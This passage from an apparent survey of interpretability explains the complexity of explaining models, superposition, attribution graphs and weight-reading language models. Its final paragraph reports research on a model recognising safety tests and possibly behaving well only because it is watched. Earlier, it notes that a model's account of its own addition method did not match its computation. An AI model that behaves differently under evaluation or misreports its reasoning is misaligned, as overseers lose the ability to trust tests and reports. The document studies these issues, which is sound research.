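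A bound for one prompt doesn't cover a differently worded prompt, and the tool still needs an exact test for what counts as a bad answer. Such a test is easy to write when the answer must be valid code. It's much harder to write for dangerous advice, because nobody can define dangerous advice exactly in terms of words, just as nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels.

### When a proof is also an explanation

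Some proofs give a reason that a person can follow. The neuron rejects every applicant with neither work experience nor good grades because the other two facts add at most 3.563 to a score that starts at −8.680. Calculating the score for each of the four kinds of such applicant would also prove this, but it wouldn't give a general reason.

Branch-and-bound proofs are often long lists of cases. A tool may split a problem into thousands of cases and prove each one with a long calculation. The result can establish that a network gives a photograph of a cat on a sofa the same label throughout the input range, but not whether the network responded to the cat or the sofa.

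In many SV-COMP categories, a software verifier that reports a proof must also supply a correctness witness, which another tool has to confirm. The witness can contain invariants, such as the fact that a counter never exceeds the length of an array. A programmer can read this and understand why the program never goes past the end of the array. VNN-COMP requires neural network verifiers to supply evidence for counterexamples, but requiring checkable proofs is still a long-term goal.

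A failed proof can also be informative because it may produce a counterexample, which is a change to the input that alters the decision. A tool that searches gradually larger ranges can find the smallest such change. If the bounds are loose, the tool may be unable to show that a fact is unnecessary, so it gives the applicant a reason that is sufficient but longer than necessary.

Researchers have also tried to use explanations to shorten proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a model is is to run it on every possible input, which takes almost 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. Someone who understands how the model finds the largest number can skip much of this work by proving that each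 step works correctly.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use this to test an explanation. The researchers write a verifier program that uses the model's parameters and the proposed explanation to calculate an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should keep the calculation short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the real one. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the calculation will be long or the guarantee will be weak.

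Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it. A serious obstacle was that no explanation accounts for every detail of the parameters. The unexplained parts look like random noise, and their effects probably mostly cancel out. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which their effects all add up, and these allowances accumulate from step to step. The models had one layer and did a toy task, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into how the models worked.

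## How hard the same question is for different kinds of model

If the model is a single neuron, an interval tool needs only one multiplication per fact to prove that work experience and good grades are enough for admission. For a network with *n* ReLUs, a complete method may have to split the problem into $2^n$ cases. Barceló and colleagues propose using such differences to compare kinds of model. They take one question, such as "What is the smallest change that would alter this decision?", and work out how quickly the time to answer it grows with the model's size. They call linear models more interpretable than networks with respect to that question if it is fundamentally easier to answer for linear models.

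### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into classes according to how fast the work can grow. Five of them matter here:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. By convention, these count as easy.
- NP contains yes/no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. "Can changing at most three facts overturn this decision?" is an example, because checking a proposed change takes one run of the model. The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, and a fast method for one of them would provide fast methods for all the others.
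- coNP contains problems for which a program can quickly check a counterexample. "Do these two facts guarantee admission?" is an example, because one rejected applicant who has both facts settles it. The hardest of these problems are coNP-complete.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems such as "Is there a set of at most three facts that guarantees this decision?" Someone may propose a set, but checking it is itself a coNP problem.
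- #P contains counting problems, such as "How many kinds of applicant would the college admit?" Computer scientists believe that the hardest of these, the #P-complete problems, are harder than anything in the other four classes.

All the comparisons below rest on standard assumptions, above all that P and NP are different.

Barceló and colleagues consider four questions about three kinds of model. Their decision diagrams include all decision trees and are slightly more general than the diagrams in the section on Bayesian networks, because different branches may test the features in different orders. Their linear models are single neurons.

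| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting accepted inputs | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No question is easier to answer for networks than for the other models, which supports the common belief that networks are the hardest to interpret. Diagrams and linear models are harder to rank.

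### Two easy entries

Finding a minimum change in a linear model only requires sorting the facts by how much they contribute to the score. For example, the admissions neuron gives the applicant with all four facts a score of 5.825. Good grades contribute 5.567, work experience 5.375, first-time status 2.234 and the exam 1.329. Without good grades, her score would be 0.258, and she would still get in. No other fact contributes more, so no single change can get her rejected. Without work experience as well, her score would be −5.117, so the minimum change is two facts. The same approach works with any number of facts, because each one adds the same amount to the score whatever the others are.

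A decision diagram needs a different method, which works backwards from the decisions. Here again is the college's five-question diagram:

```
1  W?   yes: go to 2    no: go to 3
2  G?   yes: admit      no: go to 4
3  G?   yes: go to 4    no: reject
4  F?   yes: go to 5    no: reject
5  E?   yes: admit      no: reject
```

For the rejected applicant who has only the exam and good grades, the program works out how many facts about him would have to change for him to get from each question to "admit". From question 5 the number is zero, because he passed the exam. From question 4 it is one, because he would have to be a first-time applicant. It is also one from question 3, and zero from question 2. At question 1, he can either change his answer and go to question 2, or keep it and go to question 3. Both routes require one change in total, so the number from question 1 is one. The program visits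 each question once, however many applicants the diagram covers.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

A network can encode the vertex cover problem, an NP-complete problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For example, suppose a museum's rooms are joined by corridors, and a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads out of it. The problem is to watch all the corridors with as few guards as possible.

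The network has one yes/no input for each room, which is 1 if the room has a guard. For a corridor between rooms *A* and *B*, it has an inner neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-A-B)$$

This value is 1 if neither room has a guard and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up these values and outputs "yes" only if the total is zero, meaning every corridor has a guard watching it.

With no guards, the network outputs "no". The minimum change that turns this into a "yes" is to add the smallest sufficient set of guards. A program that could quickly find minimum changes in every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve the museum's problem, along with every other problem in NP. Sorting fails here because how much a guard helps depends on where the others are.

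Barceló and colleagues prove the general version by building logic gates out of neurons. ReLU(1 − *x*) computes "not *x*", ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) computes "*x* and *y*", and these two are enough to build any logical formula. Counting the inputs that a network accepts can therefore mean counting the inputs that make a logical formula true, which is why that entry is #P-complete.

These proofs need only a few layers, so the classes in the table don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. On a finer scale, and with some restrictions on the weights, Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum changes are easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36, but their result doesn't separate 6 layers from 12.

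### Where diagrams and linear models swap places

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for linear models but NP-complete for decision diagrams, even simple trees. In a tree, how much a fact matters depends on the answers to earlier questions, so there is no fixed ranking of facts to sort by.

For a tree, it is still easy to find *a* sufficient reason that contains no unnecessary facts. A program can free one fact at a time, as the interval tool did for the neuron. But it is hard to make sure that no shorter reason exists.

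Even an irreducible reason is hard to find for networks. If a model admits everybody, its only irreducible sufficient reason is the empty set, since no facts are needed to guarantee admission. Finding one such reason therefore reveals whether the model ever rejects anyone. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) uses this argument to explain why the problem is NP-hard when a model can represent its rule in any form.

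The order of difficulty reverses when the task is to count the kinds of applicant who would be admitted. In the college's diagram, a program can again work backwards. Half of all combinations of answers lead from question 5 to admission, so a quarter do from question 4, an eighth from question 3 and five eighths from question 2. The average of the last two is three eighths, so the college would admit six of the sixteen kinds of applicant.

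For a linear model, the program has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. With the round weights from the first section (2, 1, 1 and 2, with a threshold of 4), it can keep a tally of how many combinations produce each total:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last three columns add up to six. With forty facts and no weight above 2, the tally would need at most 81 columns to cover more than a trillion kinds of applicant. But if the weights are long decimals, hardly any two combinations have the same total, and each new fact can double the size of the tally. Exact counting is #P-complete for this reason. A program can still approximate the count for a linear model to any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time, which is not possible for networks in general.

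The college's naive Bayes classifier is also a linear model, so the sorting method of Marques-Silva and colleagues can quickly explain one decision at a time, but compiling the whole classifier into a diagram is NP-hard. As the table shows, counting is hard for linear models but easy for diagrams, so a fast compiler would also provide a fast way to count for linear models. The best form of the model therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to count admitted applicants should compile the classifier if she can, while someone who wants the shortest reason for one decision should sort the original factors.

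### Rule sets and groups of models

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that if-then rules can be harder to explain than trees, although people often recommend short lists of rules, like the college's original three-line rule, as an interpretable alternative to networks. Finding an irreducible sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a set of rules, even if every rule is short, and finding a minimum change is NP-hard. For a single tree, both problems are in P.

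This is difficult because several rules together can guarantee a decision that none of them guarantees alone. In the example from the section on Bayesian networks, a college with the rules "W and G" and "F but not W" admits every first-time applicant with good grades, although neither rule gives that as a reason. To check a reason, a program may have to work out whether the rules together cover every remaining case, whereas in a tree it only has to look at the endings that the applicant could still reach. The problem is manageable if there are few rules, as at the college.

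Many practical systems combine the outputs of several models by vote, as a random forest does with decision trees. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) includes NP-hardness results for random forests, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine voting systems more broadly in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* With enough trees, all four questions become as hard as they are for networks. Using fewer trees makes them easier, but shrinking each tree does not. Three trees with 100 endings each have a million combinations of endings, and a program can check them all, because each combination fixes all three votes. A hundred such trees have $10^{200}$ combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones, although finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard even for one tree.

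Linear models lose their advantage much sooner, because the minimum-change question is already NP-complete for two of them. Suppose one model outputs yes if numbers chosen from a list add up to at least 100, and the other outputs yes if they add up to at most 100. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 100. Deciding whether any selection from a list adds up to a given total is another well-known NP-complete problem.

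### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values of the other inputs, including combinations that would never occur. Suppose a decision tree tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. A set of pixels might guarantee the answer "0" for every real picture of a digit, but not if the remaining pixels showed part of a cat. Under the strict definition, the reason would then have to include more pixels than pictures of digits require.

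One remedy is to train a second model to recognise realistic inputs and ignore everything it rejects. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that this can cancel the advantage of a simple model. If the second model is a neural network, finding a minimum change for a decision tree goes from P to NP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient reason for a linear model goes from P to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Even for a simple tree, the search now has to find inputs that the network accepts, and the network could encode the museum puzzle.

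If the second model is also a tree, a program can merge the two into one tree of manageable size, so the questions stay in the same complexity classes. Two linear models generally can't be merged into one. The minimum-change question becomes NP-complete for them, because the second model can set an upper limit on the total while the first sets a lower one.

People often choose trees and linear models because they are easy to explain, but describing realistic inputs accurately may require a network. Explanations that are both exact and realistic may therefore be hard to get.

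### Explaining a model on average

Another way to get shorter reasons is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee, but this makes the problem harder for individual decisions. For example, the applicant with work experience, a first application, a passed exam and poor grades was admitted. If we keep only her work experience and choose the other facts at random, five of the eight combinations lead to admission. If we also keep her poor grades, only one in four does, so keeping more facts can make the actual decision less likely. A program that drops one fact at a time can therefore stop too early, because dropping either of two facts alone may lower the probability too far even when dropping both would be fine. Finding irreducible reasons of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

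*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that the difficulty disappears for averages over all inputs. Suppose we pick an applicant at random, keep some facts about them and redraw the others at random. If we keep work experience and good grades, the decision stays the same 81 per cent of the time on average. If we keep only one of the two, that falls to 66 per cent. Keeping another fact never lowers this average, so we can find an irreducible explanation by dropping facts one at a time. With a target of 80 per cent, work experience and good grades are an irreducible explanation of the model as a whole.

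This method runs in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It is also polynomial for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including a neural network, if it averages over a fixed set of recorded inputs. An auditor could use it to find which facts usually drive a model's decisions, but it gives no guarantee for a particular applicant, and a fixed set of records may leave out unusual people.

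### General Bayesian networks and transformers

The table has no column for Bayesian networks more complicated than naive Bayes. With hidden variables, calculating even one exact probability can be #P-hard, so computing a single decision may be infeasible, let alone explaining it. But Darwiche and Hirth showed that once the network is compiled into a suitable circuit, linear time is enough to derive a "complete reason", a single formula that represents all the sufficient reasons for a decision.

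When features have more than two values, Zhang and Darwiche can also compute more informative reasons from their circuits in linear time. For their patient with a normal heart rate, the formula can include the condition "normal or high", since a high rate would have supported the decision equally well. So for general Bayesian networks, most of the computation goes into compiling the network, and explaining a decision afterwards takes comparatively little.

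The hardness results for neural networks should also apply to transformers. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a neural network as any architecture at least as expressive as a ReLU network, and transformers normally contain layers of that general type. Checking a proposed change still takes only one run of the model when the input length is fixed, so finding a minimum change should be no harder than NP-complete.

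### Worst cases and real models

These complexity classes all describe worst cases. A network can contain the museum puzzle, but nobody has shown that training on admissions records produces anything like it. The winner of the 2026 verification competition solved 94 per cent of the problems in the main track, although checking such properties is coNP-complete in general. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for features of a model that better predict the difficulty in practice.

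The length of the answer is one such feature. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that when the smallest change is short, a program can find it for any model that runs quickly by trying every change up to that length. With 100 yes/no facts, there are 166,750 ways to change at most three, which is manageable even for a fairly large network, but about 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten.

The complexity classes also measure time relative to the size of the model, which can make decision diagrams seem easier to analyze than they are. Counting takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, but a diagram may be exponentially larger than a linear model with the same decision function. Someone choosing between the two would need to compare their actual sizes.

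The more basic objection is that an explanation can be easy for a computer to find but hard for a person to understand. Barceló and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model with 10,000 features, but that reason might contain thousands of them. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision tree whose classification of one image of a handwritten digit has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which have little in common. The paper therefore recommends finding the features that appear in every reason and those that appear in none, which is easy to compute for a tree.

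This objection seems to rule out treating the table as a ranking of how well people understand models. Someone who has already decided what to ask can still use it to see which questions may become impractical to answer as a model grows.

### Unneeded conditions in decision trees

Even in a decision tree small enough to read, the path to a decision may be a poor explanation. If we write the college's diagram as a tree, it has eight paths, and six contain at least one unneeded condition. One of those six is for the applicant who has everything except work experience. Like her dynamic slice, it includes the fact that she has never worked, so she might wrongly conclude that this helped her.

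Reordering the questions can't remove all the redundancy. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that a tree can avoid unneeded conditions only if a set of irreducible rules can cover all the cases without overlapping. The college's rules overlap, since the applicant with all four facts satisfies all three.

Decision trees used in practice often have paths with unneeded conditions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) includes a textbook tree with two questions and three paths, one of which has an unneeded condition. Izza and colleagues found such conditions in published trees and in trees from many learning programs, including programs designed to produce the smallest or simplest trees possible. In one such tree, a path had five conditions when two were enough. They warn that in medicine, unneeded conditions could distract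 a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

Removing the unneeded conditions from a path in a decision tree takes polynomial time, and in experiments it took almost no time. A college that uses a decision tree could therefore run this step before sending an applicant the reasons for its decision.

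## Recovering readable algorithms from trained neural networks

Sufficient reasons and minimum changes depend only on which decisions a program makes, but mechanistic interpretability researchers want to know how a network reaches its decisions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

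### Variables without names

Olah compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled program, which suggests starting by identifying the variables. A compiled program usually has no variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory belong together as one variable, and then what each variable represents. Olah considers this the central task for neural networks too. A weight determines how one activation (a neuron's value during a run) affects a later one, so interpreting the weight requires knowing what both activations represent.

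He considers this even more important than modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder.

Ordinary software is easier to analyze because processors handle memory in bytes, so most bytes hold a single thing. Olah suggests that functions such as ReLU have a similar effect because they act on each neuron separately, which encourages training to line up each feature (a meaningful property of the input) with one neuron. If that always happened, researchers could analyze a network one neuron at a time, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

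### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Elhage and colleagues examined this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose an inner layer of the college's network can pass on only two numbers, but three rare facts about applicants matter. Training might give the facts these patterns:

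| Fact | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Science prize | 1 | 0 |
| National sports team | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Military service | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a fact, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that fact's pattern and adds the results. For an applicant with only a science prize, this gives 1 for the prize and −0.5 for each of the other two facts, which ReLU turns into 0. The other facts work the same way, so three facts fit into two numbers without error as long as nobody has more than one of them. For an applicant with a prize and a place on a national team, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer recovers 0.5 instead of 1 for each of those facts. If such applicants are rare, the network loses little accuracy.

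Neither number is a variable in the programmer's sense. The first is −0.5 both for an athlete and for someone who served in the military. An analyst can recover W and G from the two neurons that compute W + G and W − G by adding and subtracting their outputs. But here there are three facts and only two numbers, so no rearrangement can give each fact its own number.

Researchers train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. This method assumes that the activations are made of such features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions that assumption.

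Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now doubts that superposition explains why neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The share of easily interpreted neurons in InceptionV1's last layer rose from almost none to 99–100 per cent with newer architectural features and no change in the network's size or training data.

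Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. Some functions that seemed unrelated had developed from one another. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first building a substitute. But the essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how an auditor treats weak activations. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but notes that the field set out to explain and predict behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text might still do something else on an unusual prompt.

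### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model produces its next word from a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and layers of neurons, which process each word separately. Researchers replace the neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to produce nearly the same outputs. The transcoder has a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

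To make a graph for one prompt, they run the original model and record which words its attention draws on. They then keep this attention pattern fixed and swap in the transcoder. Where the transcoder's output differs from the original layers' output, they add the difference back as an "error node", so the final output exactly matches the original model's for this prompt. With attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant. The input to every feature is therefore a sum of contributions, like the admissions neuron's score.

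The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. They can typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the influence that the graph explains. As with NNSlicer's cutoff, nothing guarantees that the omitted parts don't matter. The researchers then group features with similar roles.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin", and the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento".

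### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku instead has two routes that run side by side:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

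Neither route is enough by itself. But if, for example, the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. It is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts a journal issue's year from its volume number. In this way it resembles a subroutine that several parts of a program use. The graph can be tested by suppressing this feature, which should disrupt the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size.

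When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer was the textbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph. A model's explanation of its method therefore can't replace examining its computation.

### What the graphs leave out

Like an attribution graph, a dynamic slice covers a single run, but the slice contains instructions from the program itself, while the graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original. Without the error nodes, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

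The error nodes correct the output without explaining it. Suppose that at each of three steps, three quarters of a feature's input comes from labelled features and the rest from error nodes. Only about 42 per cent of the final result would then trace back to the prompt through labelled features alone.

Knowledge Atlas' notes on the research, *Circuit Tracing*, report that only about a quarter of prompts produced satisfying insight. According to the notes, the graphs are also harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output, and they don't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 follow-up that extends the graphs to explain attention.

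A replacement can also produce the right outputs in the wrong way. Suppose one part of the college's network responds to work experience, but in the replacement's training data, the applicants with work experience are exactly those with good grades. A replacement that responds to grades would match the original on this data, but its graph would show grades instead of work experience. Changing only work experience in the original network would reveal the mistake, which is why the intervention step matters.

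### Networks with known algorithms

Interventions can support an explanation of a trained network, but researchers can't check that explanation against a known algorithm, because nobody wrote one. One way around this is to build a network from a known algorithm. Lindner and colleagues did this with Tracr (2023), a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights.

One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "x a c x", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr implements the first step with neurons and the second with attention, and stores each variable in its own part of the network's memory. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare the results with the program.

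A method that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on harder networks, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method is reliable. Compiled networks are unusually tidy because a compiler doesn't need to squeeze variables together. Lindner and colleagues therefore also compressed some of their networks, which forced variables into superposition.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models to have a simpler structure. Almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task.

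One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any quotation mark, while another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Attention then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task after the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and deleting its few connections made the model fail.

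The algorithm is "find the opening quotation mark and use the same kind", which reads like a programmer's comment. Another circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the brackets in the text. Recovering this algorithm helped the researchers predict that the model would make mistakes on long texts, which dilute the average, and they used this to make it fail.

These models need much more computation than ordinary models with the same abilities. The researchers also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The paper has only preliminary results on explaining existing models, which are the ones people mostly want explained.

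### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that transcoders approximate a network with functions of a different form, which makes their explanations hard to relate to the network's weights. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits up the weights themselves.

The two neurons that compute W + G and W − G show the idea. Their weights are:

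| | W | G |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1 | −1 |

We can split this table into two components, one containing only the W column and the other only the G column, that add up to the original weights. For an applicant without good grades, the G component is multiplied by zero, so deleting it wouldn't change the output. Each component handles one fact, although each neuron mixes two. In a larger network, a component doesn't have to match a single column, because it can read a combination of inputs and write to a combination of neurons.

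The method searches for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Deleting any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, must also have little effect on the output.

That last requirement matters because parts can cancel each other out. The network described earlier adds 3 × ReLU(F) to the usual score and then subtracts it. Deleting both terms changes nothing, so a test that removed all the seemingly unneeded parts at once would wrongly suggest that neither term was active. Deleting only one would change a first-time applicant's score by 3. During training, the method therefore searches for the combination of deletions that does the most damage.

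Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They traced how components interact when the model closes brackets and when it chooses between words such as "his" and "her". They also found computations spread over several attention heads, the units that each do part of a layer's attention. Methods that treat each head separately would split up these computations.

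As a further test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, much as a programmer edits code after finding the relevant lines. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label. But the model is tiny by current standards, and they describe the edit as a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

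### Language models that read weights

Olah's comparison can be applied more literally by giving a network's weights, the "binary", to a language model and asking what the network does. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game a small network had been trained to play by examining its weights. They also reported that it raised another model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of that model's weights.

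*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested the reading part on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. For two networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Claude named the dataset with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It also correctly noticed that the final weights separated four of the ten outputs from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

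Ahmed then rearranged the outputs to put the vehicles in different positions. The model still found the right group of four, but it named every class wrongly because it relied on the standard order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, leaving a network that classified only 7.78 per cent of images correctly, the model still suggested CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs, and gave the label "frog" to an output favoured by a feature that responded most strongly to trees.

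The model found real numerical patterns but interpreted them based on familiar datasets. A human reverse engineer could make the same mistake after recognising a common file layout. An auditor would need to check whether the explanation differs when the labels or weights change.

Most of these results come from single runs, and they don't refute the findings about GPT-6 Astra. In their game prompt, Takehi and colleagues also told the model what each input represented, a starting point that Ahmed's prompts didn't provide. Ahmed mentions another project, Weight Oracles, which trained language models specifically to read weights and let them use code for some calculations. These models simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on new cases.

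### When several algorithms fit

Even with a perfect record of every activation, there may be no single correct algorithm to recover. Suppose the college interviews applicants whose exam results and grades disagree. A small network could compute

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(E+G),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(E+G-1)$$

and offer an interview if *a* − 2*b* is at least 1:

| The applicant has | *a* | *b* | *a* − 2*b* | Interview |
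|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

Here are three descriptions of its algorithm:

- **One but not both:** check that the applicant has at least one of the two facts, and that they don't have both.
- **Different answers:** ask "At least one?" and "Both?", and offer an interview if the answers differ.
- **Counting:** count the facts, subtract 2 if the applicant has both, and check whether at least 1 remains.

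All three descriptions give the right decision for every applicant, but an intervention can rule out "different answers". If we set *b* to 1 for an applicant who has neither fact, the answers become "no" and "yes", so this description predicts an interview. But the network's total is −2, which means no interview.

Interventions can't distinguish between the other two, because both make the same predictions for all six combinations of *a* (0, 1 or 2) and *b* (0 or 1). So we can't tell whether the network is doing logic or arithmetic.

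*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that, in general, one algorithm can match several circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) and one circuit can match several algorithms.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) examines causal abstraction, a formal way of testing explanations by intervention. Researchers match each variable in a proposed algorithm to part of the network's activations. They then copy that part from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies it should.

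Sutter and colleagues proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They even got perfect results for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, because the mapping in effect did the computation itself. A successful test is therefore little evidence that a network implements an algorithm unless researchers limit the mapping. They can allow only linear mappings, for instance, but this assumes that networks store variables in a linear form.

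In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the most concise explanation that is faithful to every part of the network. This would exclude a short algorithm that needs an enormous mapping, if the mapping counts towards the length. It may not give a unique answer, though, because they accept that an explanation's complexity depends on who is interpreting it. For example, a logician and an accountant might disagree about which explanation of the interview network is the most concise.

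Sun and Toneva ask instead whether two networks use the same algorithm, which may be possible to determine without describing the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They treat the two algorithms as equivalent if a network's internal activations resemble the other network's at least as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

Researchers tested a similarity score on networks with known algorithms. Each network had to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote four programs that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, turned each program into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each transformer. The score was high for networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

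For language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the score averaged 0.73 within one model family, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. Researchers might therefore be able to study a small model in place of a larger one from the same family. But Sun and Toneva needed earlier research to know which parts of the models they could safely change in these tests.

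Conventional software has a milder version of the same problem. Different source programs can compile to the same binary, so a reverse engineer can't always recover the original source, and usually doesn't need to. "One but not both" and "counting" both fit the interview network, but this does little harm because they predict the same result for every change we could make to *a* and *b*. The problem is more serious when two explanations make the same predictions for everything researchers have tested but would make different ones for a new input.

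### Less ambitious goals

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to recover complete algorithms. One of them, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and measures progress on practical test tasks. It had previously published negative results for sparse autoencoders on such tasks.

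In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discusses Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. A safety test is less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Researchers can look for signs of this recognition in the activations and suppress them to see what changes, without knowing the model's whole algorithm.

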